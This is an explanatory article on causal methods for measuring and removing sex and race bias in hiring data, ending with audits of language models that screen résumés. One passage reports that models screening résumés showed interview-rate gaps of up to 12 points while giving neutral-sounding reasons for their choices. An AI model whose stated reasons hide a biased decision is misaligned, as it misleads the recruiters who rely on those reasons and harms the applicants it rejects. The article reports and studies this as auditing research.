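A woman with a computer science degree gets a higher score than a man with one because the degree is stronger evidence that she is keen. It places her among the keenest fifth of women, but places him only among the keenest three-fifths of men. If the employer fills its 270 places with the highest scorers, it hires all 100 female computer scientists and 170 of the 300 male ones. It therefore hires 20% of the women and 34% of the men, a gap of 14 percentage points.

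Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed race and sex had affected all three, so they worked out how far each student's earlier grades and exam score were above or below what race and sex predicted, and used only those differences. The prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The loss of accuracy is modest, and part of it may not be a real loss, because they thought the first-year grades were biased too.

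Plečko and Bareinboim raise two serious weaknesses of the criterion. One is that unfair effects can cancel out. In their example, women do their jobs better than men, and a biased executive adds just enough to men's salaries to offset the difference. Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the executive is underpaying women for their work.

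The records also can't establish what would have happened to a particular person, even if everyone agrees on the graph. Suppose the traits that draw women to computer science put men off it, so that a man studies it if his U is above 0.4. Men still have a 60% chance of studying it, the hiring table is unchanged, and the direct and indirect effects are still 10 and 12 points. But under the original equations all 100 female computer scientists would also have chosen the subject if they had been men, and under the new ones none of them would. Kusner and colleagues accept that assumptions of this sort are generally impossible to test, and say that users should treat such models as provisional. The models are therefore hard to rely on when an employer has to justify a score to a rejected applicant.

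### Proxies and resolving variables

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) judge the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision, rather than individual counterfactuals, and ask the analyst to label the variables along those paths. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute affects in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory; their example is the choice of department at Berkeley. A proxy is any variable on one of these paths that the analyst thinks should not influence the decision, such as a person's appearance in a photograph or the language they speak at home.

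Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to use the labels. Under the sceptical view, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The choice of view determines how unlabelled variables are treated, and these could be most of the variables in a model with hundreds of features.

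With no resolving variables, the sceptical view becomes a causal version of demographic parity, which forbids any influence of gender but allows a gap due to confounding. If the only resolving variable is the true outcome, it becomes a causal version of equalised odds and has the same weakness when the "true outcome" is the employer's own past decisions.

The formal requirement for proxies is that intervening to change the proxy would not change the distribution of predictions. Deleting the proxy from the data may not meet this requirement. Suppose a recruiter rates applicants after a phone call, and a typically male name adds β points to the rating. A program that has only the rating still favours applicants with male names. If it also has the names, it can subtract β from the ratings of applicants with male names. In the linear models that Kilbertus and colleagues analyse, the corrected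 predictor has this form, λ(X − βP), where X is the rating, P is 1 for a male name and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight learned from the data.

Kusner and colleagues found something similar for car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges that race, but a linear model that uses both colour and race avoids this because it can separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

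In the worked example, the verdict on the 22-point gap depends on the criterion and on the label for the major:

| Criterion | Label for the major | Points that count as unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | None needed | 22 |
| Sceptical view | Resolving | 10 |
| Sceptical view | None | 22 |
| Benevolent view, first name a proxy | None | Up to 10 |
| Benevolent view, first name a proxy | Proxy | 12 to 22 |

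The benevolent rows give ranges because the graph in the worked example has no node for the first name. If recruiters' prejudice works entirely through names, all 10 points of the direct effect pass through a proxy and count as discrimination. If some of the prejudice comes from meeting applicants in person, that part doesn't count unless the analyst adds appearance to the graph and labels it a proxy too. The benevolent view would allow even a direct arrow from gender to the decision, so it is a poor safeguard when the graph omits variables.

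Calling the major a resolving variable also has the drawback of permitting any effect of gender that goes through the major, however much weight the model puts on the major. The model trained without the gender column then passes, because gender affects its predictions only through the major. But some of the extra weight it gives computer science comes from the employer's old preference for men.

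Labels also become more complicated when one mediator affects another. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) consider sex, education, employment and salary. If an analyst accepts education as a justification, the method allows sex to affect salary through education, including through education's effect on employment, but forbids the path from sex through employment to salary that bypasses education. Employment therefore lies on both an allowed path and a forbidden one.

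The two camps are closer than their main definitions suggest. In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues judge the effect of course choice in the Berkeley case acceptable if the applicant controlled that choice. They define a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness, which applies only to the paths an analyst considers unfair. If the analyst accepts the path through the major, this version counts the same 10 points of the worked example's gap as unfair as the sceptical view does.

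## Editing the causal model and generating corrected data

An analyst with a causal model of the records can separately change the direct part (10 points) and the indirect part (12 points) of the gap in the worked example. The analyst edits the equation that produces the unfair part, runs the edited model to generate new applicant records, and trains the hiring algorithm on those records.

Editing the causal model can target the specific source of bias. Reweighing treated the worked example's two employers alike, although only the first one prefers men. Cutting the arrow from Gender to Hired removes the first employer's preference and leaves the second employer's hiring rates unchanged. The analyst also has to state which arrow is unfair, so an auditor or a rejected applicant can dispute that specific choice. However, any mistake in the graph or the equations carries over into the corrected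 data.

### Cutting arrows in the worked example

The first employer gives each applicant a hiring chance of 0.1 + 0.3 × Major + 0.1 × Gender, where Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women. The obvious way to cut the arrow from Gender to Hired is to delete the last term. But that treats everyone as a woman, and the employer would hire only 220 people instead of 270. Setting Gender to 1 for everyone treats them all as men and produces 320 hires. To keep the number at 270, we replace the applicant's own gender in this equation with the gender of someone picked at random from the whole pool:

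hiring chance = 0.1 + 0.3 × Major + 0.1 × R, where R is 1 or 0 with equal probability

The record still shows the applicant's true gender, but gender no longer affects the result. R adds 5 points on average, so computer scientists of either gender have a 45% chance and everyone else has a 15% chance. We can cut the arrow from Gender to Major in the same way, which gives everyone a 40% chance of having studied computer science.

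| Arrows cut | Men hired | Women hired | All hired | Gap in the new records | Gap in a gender-blind model's scores for real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 16% | 27% | 22 points | 13.7 points |
| Gender → Hired | 33% | 21% | 27% | 12 points | 12 points |
| Gender → Major | 32% | 22% | 27% | 10 points | 12 points |
| Both | 27% | 27% | 27% | 0 | 12 points |

The last column shows the results when the employer trains a model on the new records, without the gender column, and uses it on applicants like the original 1,000. A model trained on any of the three edited data sets gives computer scientists a 45% chance and everyone else 15%. Because 60% of the real men but only 20% of the real women studied computer science, the men's average score is 33% and the women's is 21%. This gap remains even after cutting Gender → Major because that edit changes degrees only in the training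 data, not among future applicants.

The edits improve the scores slightly by lowering the premium for a computer science degree to its true value of 30 points. But if the employer fills its 270 places with the highest scorers, every place still goes to a computer scientist, and the gap is still 27 points.

### D-BIAS

D-BIAS, the tool Ghai and Mueller built, lets a user make such edits by clicking on a picture of the graph. The tool first uses the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, to search the data for a graph. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link when a statistical test suggests that the two variables are independent, either overall or among people who are alike in other respects. It then applies a set of rules to turn as many of the remaining links as possible into arrows. Finally, the tool fits an equation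 for each variable that has causes in the graph, using linear regression for numeric variables and a logit model for categorical ones.

The user then corrects the graph by adding, deleting or reversing arrows. After each change, the tool shows whether the graph fits the data better or worse. This step matters because the search can make absurd mistakes, such as an arrow from marital status to gender in US census data.

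Once the graph looks right, the user can list every path from gender to the decision and choose which arrows to change. A slider sets a weight α for each arrow. A weight of 0 deletes the arrow, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles it. To simulate a variable, the tool starts with the constant term of its equation and adds the following amount for each direct cause:

α × β × x + (1 − α) × β × r

Here β is the strength of the arrow, x is the applicant's actual value for the cause, and r is a random number from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as x. When α is 0, only r matters, much as in the worked example. Setting α to 0.5 for the arrow from Gender to Hired would halve the direct effect and leave a gap of 17 points. Setting it to 2 would widen the gap to 32 points, although the employer would still hire 27% of applicants.

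The tool simulates only the variables that an edited arrow points to and the variables downstream of them. It copies everything else from the original data. If the user deletes the arrow from Gender to Major, applicants get new majors and new hiring decisions but keep their age and work experience. The tool then rescales simulated numbers to their original mean and spread, and adjusts the probabilities for categories until each category's share of applicants is close to the original.

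The simulation loses some information about individuals. Its equation has no term for other factors that made an applicant do better or worse than the model predicts, so someone the employer hired despite a low predicted chance may appear as rejected in the new data. Ghai and Mueller also warn that errors in the fitted equations can outweigh the effect of a small edit, such as weakening an arrow by 5%.

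#### The hiring test

Ghai and Mueller tested the tool on 4,000 made-up job applicants, each described by nine variables. They wrote the equations that generated the data, so they knew the true causal graph. To make the test more realistic, they left out one relevant variable, scholastic aptitude. The imaginary employer hired 26% of the men and 15% of the women.

Deleting the arrow from gender to the job changed those rates to 25% and 19%, which cut the gap from 11 points to 6. Deleting the arrow from gender to major then raised the number of women with computer science degrees from 135 to 389 and lowered the number of men from 799 to 545. Rescaling kept the total at 934. The gap fell to about 1 point (1.66 in the paper's results table).

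A model trained on the corrected data agreed with the original hiring decisions 77% of the time, the same as a model trained on the original data without the gender column. The average difference between an applicant's old and new records, which Ghai and Mueller call data distortion, was 6%.

This test favours the tool because the data came from linear equations like the ones it fits. The final gap of about 1 point also applies only to the corrected records. A model trained on those records could still favour men among new applicants, since a larger share of men than women would have computer science degrees.

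The results on real data were less impressive. In a sample of US census records, the gap between the shares of men and women earning over $50,000 fell from 19 points to 6, but accuracy dropped from 82% to 75%. In records of criminal defendants, the racial gap in reoffending fell only from 12.1 points to 11.1, and accuracy dropped from 67% to 63%. Some other fairness measures improved greatly. Ghai and Mueller suggest that a gap can remain because the data lack some proxies or because linear equations are too simple.

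#### The user study and the risk of misuse

Eight graduate students and two software engineers tried D-BIAS. Most had studied computer science, but none had a background in algorithmic fairness. They compared it with an automated tool that corrected the data at the press of a button. Ghai and Mueller made up the automated tool's results to match the best D-BIAS could achieve, so that only the way of working differed. With D-BIAS, all ten participants completed their five tasks, which included finding proxies and correcting the data. On average, they rated it higher than the automated tool for trust, accountability and ease of interpretation, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding.

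None of the ten participants worked in recruitment or employment law. Their ratings don't show whether their trust was justified, since people may trust a correction more just because they made it themselves. Each task had a correct answer, so the study provides little evidence of how often users would disagree over which arrows are unfair.

Two participants worried that a biased user could misuse the tool. Ghai and Mueller showed how by doubling the strength of the arrows from gender to major and from gender to the job in the hiring data, which widened the gap from 11 points to 27. A user could also leave an unfair arrow in place and still claim to have checked the data. Ghai and Mueller recommend choosing users carefully and consulting the tool's log of edits, but the log is a weak safeguard if nobody outside the company reads it.

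### Changing only the decision

An analyst can avoid part of the problem with new applicants by leaving their features alone and editing only the step that turns features into a decision. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, took this approach. Their model has a table giving the probability of a favourable decision for each combination of its direct causes. The algorithm changes this table as little as possible while bringing the effects along unfair paths below a limit τ:

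minimise Σ (P′(v) − P(v))², subject to direct effect ≤ τ and unfair indirect effect ≤ τ

P(v) is the probability of a particular combination of features and decision in the original model, and P′(v) is its probability in the edited one. Zhang and colleagues set the limit τ at 5 percentage points, a figure from Britain's 1975 sex discrimination legislation, so the employer in the worked example could keep half of its 10-point direct preference for men. The same limits apply to effects that favour women over men. The algorithm then generates new records from the edited model.

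They argue that a model trained on the new records will learn the correction, because it learns how the decision depends on the features. Their test on US census data supports this. Sex affected income by 2.5 points directly and by 17.5 points through marital status, which they treated as an unfair path. The edit reduced these effects to 1.3 and 4.9 points in the training data. A standard classifier trained on that data then made predictions for other people. The effects in its predictions were 2.3 and 4.1 points, and it was right 80.5% of the time.

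An earlier method, used for comparison, alters the features until they no longer reveal a person's sex. It reduced the indirect effect to 5.0 points in the training data, but the effect rose to 16.7 points in the predictions, which were 81.5% accurate. A training set that looks fair can therefore still lead to unfair predictions.

Sometimes the records can't separate a fair path from an unfair one, because both run through the same variable near the start. Zhang and colleagues then remove arrows into the decision until no unfair path through that variable remains. This is safer than leaving the unfair path open, but it may discard legitimate information.

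### DECAF's three sets of cuts

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) defines a synthetic data set as fair only if the best possible model trained on it would make fair decisions about people in the original, biased population. This definition accounts for the difference between the training data and real applicants.

DECAF generates synthetic records using a small neural network for each variable, which learns to produce that variable from its direct causes. Another network learns to distinguish synthetic records from real ones, and the generating networks learn to produce records that it misclassifies. After training, the analyst can cut arrows in the causal model without retraining. For each cut arrow, DECAF replaces the cause with a random draw, a fixed value such as "male", or whichever value gives the best or worst result. Van Breugel and colleagues note that the same idea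 would work with other kinds of generator.

The arrows to cut depend on the definition of fairness:

- For fairness through unawareness, the analyst cuts the arrow between gender and the decision. If gender and the decision both affect some third variable, one of the arrows into that variable must go too, or it would give the model a way to use gender.
- For demographic parity, the analyst also cuts the link between the decision and every feature associated with gender.
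- For conditional fairness, the analyst first lists the features that may justify a difference, such as the major. The analyst then cuts the link between the decision and any feature still associated with gender among people who are alike on the listed ones.

The table shows the effect of these cuts on the worked example and on US census data, where the task was to predict high income. The last column gives the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

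| Goal | Arrows cut in the worked example | Gap in scores, worked example | Gap in predictions, census | Ranking score, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 22 points | 19.8 points | 0.781 |
| Unawareness | Gender → Hired | 12 points | 5.4 points | 0.765 |
| Conditional fairness, major allowed | Gender → Hired | 12 points | 3.9 points | 0.769 |
| Demographic parity | Gender → Hired, Major → Hired | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.672 |

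To reach demographic parity, DECAF cuts Major → Hired rather than Gender → Major. This also closes the gap for real applicants, because it makes the major useless for predicting hiring, as if the analyst had deleted that column too. The census model had other features to use, but its ranking score still dropped sharply.

That comparison counts the biased records as correct, so Van Breugel and colleagues ran another test in which they added the discrimination themselves. They changed some approvals for one ethnic group to refusals in records of credit decisions, then checked how well models predicted the original decisions. Without any cuts, the predictions got worse as the added discrimination increased. With the cuts for demographic parity, DECAF was among the best performers on all five measures of data quality, prediction and fairness. Correcting the data can therefore improve accuracy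 when the test data are free of the bias, although the researchers in this case knew which arrow was unfair because they had added it.

### Correcting the individual applicant

DECAF generates records of artificial people, and D-BIAS replaces part of a real person's record with random numbers. Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen's fairadapt (2020) changes each record but keeps the person's rank. Okanović and colleagues, who use the method, explain that it goes through the variables in causal order and adjusts each one to the corrected values of its causes.

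Suppose interviewers give men higher ratings. A woman with a computer science degree has a rating of 62, which is better than 80% of women with that degree. If a man needs a rating of 66 to beat 80% of the men with that degree, fairadapt changes her rating to 66. She therefore remains a strong candidate, whereas a randomly drawn rating might have made her a weak one.

The method has to assume that she would have had the same rank if she had been a man. The records can't confirm this assumption or show which women would have studied computer science if they had been men.

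Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) applies the correction when the model makes a prediction, so nobody has to publish or train on altered records. The method fits a causal model to the original data. For each new applicant, it estimates the hidden factors behind the applicant's features, recalculates the features that gender affected along an unfair path, and bases the decision on the result.

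In the worked example, suppose the analyst considers both paths unfair and wants to score everyone as a man. A woman with a computer science degree would also have had one if she were a man, so she scores 50%. A woman with another degree would have had an even chance of studying computer science if she were a man, so she scores 35%, halfway between 50% and 20%. The men keep their scores of 50% and 20%, and both groups average 38%. If the analyst considers only the direct path unfair, the women keep their actual majors and average 26%.

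Unlike editing the training data, this kind of correction applies to real applicants' features. But it requires knowing the applicant's gender when the decision is made, which may expose an employer to the same legal objection as separate cut-offs for men and women.

### Race and sex together

Correcting for sex and race separately can miss people who face both kinds of bias. For example, if an applicant pool has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, an employer could hire only Black men and white women, in equal numbers. Its hires would be balanced by sex and by race but would include no Black women.

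*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) adds a term for the combination of race and sex to each equation, so the model can represent a disadvantage for Black women that is larger than the sum of the disadvantages for women and for Black people. The method uses one group as a reference, usually the most disadvantaged, and calculates the score each applicant would have had as a member of it. It keeps whatever made that applicant's score higher or lower than the model predicted, and ranks everyone by the new scores. The analyst decides whether to recalculate a mediator or leave it unchanged, and can accept a mediator for sex but not for race.

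One test of this method used 2,000 simulated applicants to a moving company. Men could lift more weight than women on average, and race had no effect on lifting. The company's qualification score also penalised women and Black applicants directly. White men made up 40% of the applicants but 62% to 64% of the top 50, 100 and 200. Black women made up 14% of the applicants but 3% to 9% of those places.

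Yang and colleagues accepted lifting ability as a fair reason for a difference and removed the direct penalties. White men then got slightly more than their share of the top places, and Black men got about 1.5 times theirs. Women still did worse than men because lifting ability still counted. The total qualification score of the people selected fell by 3% to 4%, compared with at most 1% under a quota for race, although the original scores were biased.

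The result for men is odd because race didn't affect lifting in this data, so a perfect correction would have given Black and white men equal chances. Either the method overcorrected, or chance had a large effect with so few places.

In *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023) applied the method to online biographies from 28 occupations. They grouped people by gender and by whether their names suggested a European background or an African, Asian or Latin American one. The score measured how closely a biography's words matched the job title.

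A single causal model for all the occupations was of little use. Women ranked too low in some occupations and men in others, so the average effects were small and were in the wrong direction for many jobs. A separate model for each occupation did better, though not for every occupation. Women's share of the top ten rose from 4% to 12% for software engineers but fell from 10% to 6% for accountants.

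European data protection law restricts the use of ethnic data, so Rus and colleagues also tested whether the correction would still work without such data. They trained a ranking program on the corrected records, then gave it the original biographies without gender or nationality. Ranking quality didn't fall, but diversity improved only in some cases. For software engineers, women took 8% of the top ten places, compared with 10% when the program was trained on the uncorrected records. The same weakness appeared in the worked example, where new applicants arrive with uncorrected features. The test provides limited evidence about real hiring because the program used only three simple features of each biography, such as its length.

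### Applicant profiles written by a language model

Since 2026, researchers have also used an edited causal model to control what a language model writes. Causally Fair Generation, the method of Okanović and colleagues, is meant for requests such as a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment status and salary. An analyst might want thousands of these profiles to test the software of an employment service. Left to itself, a language model would choose the woman's salary from patterns in its training text. The new method takes that choice away from it, in five steps:

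1. A language model reads the request and lists the attributes that the user has supplied and the ones the user wants.
2. The program estimates from survey data how the missing attributes are distributed among people like the one described.
3. It takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and which mediators to exempt as a business necessity. The program then edits the population data with fairadapt.
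5. The program draws a complete set of attributes from the edited population and tells the language model to write a story that contains them. It checks the story and asks for another if an attribute is wrong.

If the user removes every effect of sex, men and women of the same age are equally likely to get any given combination of education, job and salary. Okanović and colleagues proved this assuming that the graph and the fitted model are right. Conversely, if someone supplies an age, a degree and a salary and asks for the person's sex, the answer depends only on the age. Differences between the sexes can still appear if the women in the requests are older or younger than the men.

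The method was tested with four language models on three US surveys and one synthetic population. Before any bias was removed, the stories were checked against the real gaps between groups. When Llama 3 used the method, the gap in the final outcome, such as salary, was off by 0.6 points on average. With only a plain request, the error was 4.1 points, and adding the correct statistics to the prompt raised it to 12.4, which suggests that giving a language model the true figures is a poor way to control what it writes.

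When the researchers removed all the effects, the average gap in final outcomes fell from 6.6 points to 0.5. In the synthetic population, they also tried keeping the effect of sex on salary that runs through education, and the gap fell from 9.3 points to about 4, as expected if the permitted part remained.

The small gaps are less surprising given that the language models only had to repeat attributes they were given, which they did between 98.7% and nearly 100% of the time. Okanović and colleagues measured the results by having another language model extract the attributes from the stories. This test would not detect a story that gives a man and a woman the same salary but describes him as ambitious and her as helpful. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee stories free of stereotypes.

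An employer would also need suitable population data, and the people in a national survey may not resemble those who apply for a particular job. The method controls invented profiles, so it does not correct a language model that scores real résumés.

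## Testing screeners by experiment, and what a path model adds

The causal methods described so far all depend on assumptions about how the applicants' records arose. An experiment avoids most of those assumptions. The experimenter writes fictitious applications, gives each one a man's or a woman's name at random, and compares the responses. Random assignment gives the two groups of applications the same degrees, experience and addresses on average. If the responses differ by more than chance would explain, the names must be the reason, and the experimenter doesn't need to know what causes what in the real applicant pool.

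Suppose we send the first employer in the worked example 1,000 fictitious applications, half of them from computer scientists, and assign the names at random. If the employer treats them like real ones, it accepts 35% of the applications with men's names and 25% of those with women's names. This 10-point gap equals the direct effect we calculated earlier from the causal graph. The second employer, which ignores gender, would show no gap.

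The test finds all 10 points only if the employer's prejudice operates when a recruiter reads the application, because a fictitious applicant can't attend an interview. It also needs a large sample. With 500 applications in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so an effect of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Fictitious applications to real employers

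Economists call this kind of experiment a correspondence study. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent 4,870 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among babies of one race, white or African-American, than the other. They dropped names that people in Chicago often failed to associate with that race. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and put an African-American name on one résumé in each pair and a white name on the other.

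Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. Most employers called nobody, while about 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% the African-American ones.

The gap was 4.1 points among the stronger résumés and 2.3 among the weaker ones. The average effect of a name therefore depends on which résumés the experimenter sends, just as the direct effect at Berkeley depended on whose applications we held fixed. The experiment provides little evidence about sex, because nearly all the applications for clerical and administrative jobs had women's names.

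Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Each job received up to eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. A Black name lowered the chance of hearing from the employer within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% for white names.

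Kline and colleagues applied to each company many times, so they could also compare companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce about one false positive among the 23.

The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap varied more across companies for sex than for race, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points compared with 1.9.

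The racial gaps varied little depending on which outside supplier ran a company's hiring website. Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms probably didn't explain the differences between companies. They also warned that such experiments can miss bias later in the hiring process, or among applicants with qualifications outside the range tested. Both studies measure the effect of a name, which may suggest things besides race.

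### Changing the name on a résumé that a language model scores

An auditor can give a program the same résumé twice under different names, whereas a human recruiter would notice the repetition. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor learns exactly how the name changes the result for that résumé. A correspondence study of human recruiters gives only averages across different applications.

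In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted Kline and colleagues' design to 14 language models. They asked each model whether to call a candidate for a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a white name and the other a Black name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.1% of the total, about the same gap as at the large employers.

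None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. The results for sex followed a similar pattern:

| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 points for white names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 for Black names | 2.1 for women |
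| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 for Black names | 0.2 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 for Black names | None detected |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None detected | None detected |

Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text, reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, and its results may not represent other models of that generation. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models, and an employer might leave it on.

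Other tests have found different patterns. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 study by An and colleagues with more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. These effects would partly cancel if an auditor combined the results for men and women. The paper also describes a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan of software that matches résumés to jobs by comparing numerical representations of their texts. That software favoured white names in 85% of comparisons. Results for one kind of screening software may therefore not apply to another.

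Bias in favour of women also appears outside English-language hiring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, with 12 pairs of men's and women's names. All five favoured women, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

The prompt can also create a bias that a simpler test would miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet to screen résumés from IT workers. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black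 applicants and women. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so a recruiter reading those reasons would not have noticed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks also found bias when résumés had no names. They listed each candidate as a member of an alumni network, either for a historically Black college, such as Howard, or for a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. A college also suggests prestige and region, so a gap between the two groups doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. Stronger evidence came from changing the models' internal activity. They used separate, made-up texts to find the pattern of activity that distinguished Black people from white people, then held it at a midpoint while the models read each résumé. This greatly reduced the effect of the college. Across all their tests, similar changes for race and gender brought every gap below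 2.5 points.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied what might happen if many employers used similar models. They had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The candidates had different qualifications drawn from the same realistic distributions, and the researchers varied one candidate's race, sex and age. Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates who matched the job, but also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants.

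Post-training also made the models agree more. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicants' race, sex and age. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, an applicant who faced prejudice at one company could try another with less of it. Finding one would be harder if most companies used models with the same bias.

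The newest models in these tests show the least bias. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs for 11 jobs, adding either a name or a statement such as "Gender: Female" in one line at the top of each CV. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly.

However, the models' answers varied even when the CVs stayed the same. In a typical run, about 30% of GPT-6 Luna's usual top five candidates dropped out of the top five, and 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's did. This variation could hide a small bias. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its scores hardly varied between runs, so the researchers could detect very small effects. Women's names raised its scores by 0.16 points out of 100 compared with men's, and Black names raised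 them by 0.24 compared with white names.

A weak effect can also mean that the model often failed to detect the signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users who stated their race, but 9% to 36% of those whose prompts contained only a name. These were chatbot users, not job applicants, but a name test of a screening program could have the same problem.

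Companies can run such tests on their own software. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write résumés for 100 fictitious candidates and nine altered versions of each, which signalled sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Their ranking program's scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set, but two other measures gave borderline results. One of these was for the neutral résumés, with no demographic signal, so a borderline result is weak evidence of bias.

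### What a changed name leaves out

In the worked example, the model trained without the gender column would pass every name test because it never receives a name. Yet it scores men 13.7 points higher than women on average. The whole gap passes through the applicant's major, including the small part that came from the employer's old preference for men. Changing the name on a résumé doesn't change the major, so a name test can't measure any of the gap.

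Yashwant and colleagues write that counterfactual fairness corresponds almost directly to this kind of test. But the two can give opposite results. A name test keeps the degree fixed, while counterfactual fairness allows for the possibility that a woman might have chosen a different degree if she had been a man. The counterfactually fair predictor in the worked example gives female computer scientists a score of 45% and male ones 35%. If it learned gender from the name, it would fail a name test by 10 percentage points.

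Random assignment also separates features that occur together in real applications. Suppose a program deducts 20 points from women with career gaps and treats everyone else equally. If 30% of real female applicants have a career gap but only 10% of the test résumés do, the average penalty measured in the test is 2 points, while the real average is 6. The experimenter can fix this by making the test résumés resemble real ones, but that requires data on the applicant pool.

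A changed name can also conflict with the rest of a résumé. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine open models that a résumé's wording can reveal demographic information even after identifying details are removed. If an experimenter puts a woman's name on a résumé that a man wrote, the model may receive signals of both sexes.

### PopResume

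Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure the effects that name tests miss. They built 60,884 résumés in which sex and race are related to education, experience and location much as they are among US workers. The résumés cover five occupations, from 17,632 registered nurses to 5,910 construction labourers. Yu and colleagues created them in four steps:

1. They drew the sex, race, age, state and education of employed people aged 18 to 44 from a US census survey.
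2. They estimated each person's years of work experience from a survey that follows American households over time.
3. They chose a first name based on sex and age, using Social Security records, and a surname based on race, using census data.
4. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, with fictional schools and with majors and job descriptions suited to the occupation.

Seven models then scored the résumés from 0 to 100 for how well the person suited the job. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini read the résumés as text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B and GPT-4o read them as images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did both.

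#### Splitting the indirect effect

Yu and colleagues start from the standard fairness model but divide its mediators into qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and address). They aim to separate differences an employer might defend as a business necessity from those it could not.

Write S(g, q, p) for the average score when the screener treats applicants as having gender g, their qualifications are those they would have had with gender q, and their proxies are those they would have had with gender p. With m for man and w for woman, the effects are:

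direct effect = S(m, w, w) − S(w, w, w)

qualification effect = ½[S(m, m, m) − S(m, w, m)] + ½[S(m, m, w) − S(m, w, w)]

proxy effect = ½[S(m, m, m) − S(m, m, w)] + ½[S(m, w, m) − S(m, w, w)]

The last two add up to the natural indirect effect, S(m, m, m) − S(m, w, w). Each is an average because the effect of better qualifications may depend on the name, and vice versa. For example, suppose S(m, w, w) is 60. Changing only the qualifications raises it to 62, changing only the proxies raises it to 63, and changing both raises it to 69. Qualifications then add 2 points with women's proxies and 6 with men's, so the qualification effect is the average, 4. The proxy effect is the average of 3 and 7, which is 5, and the two effects add up to the full 9 points.

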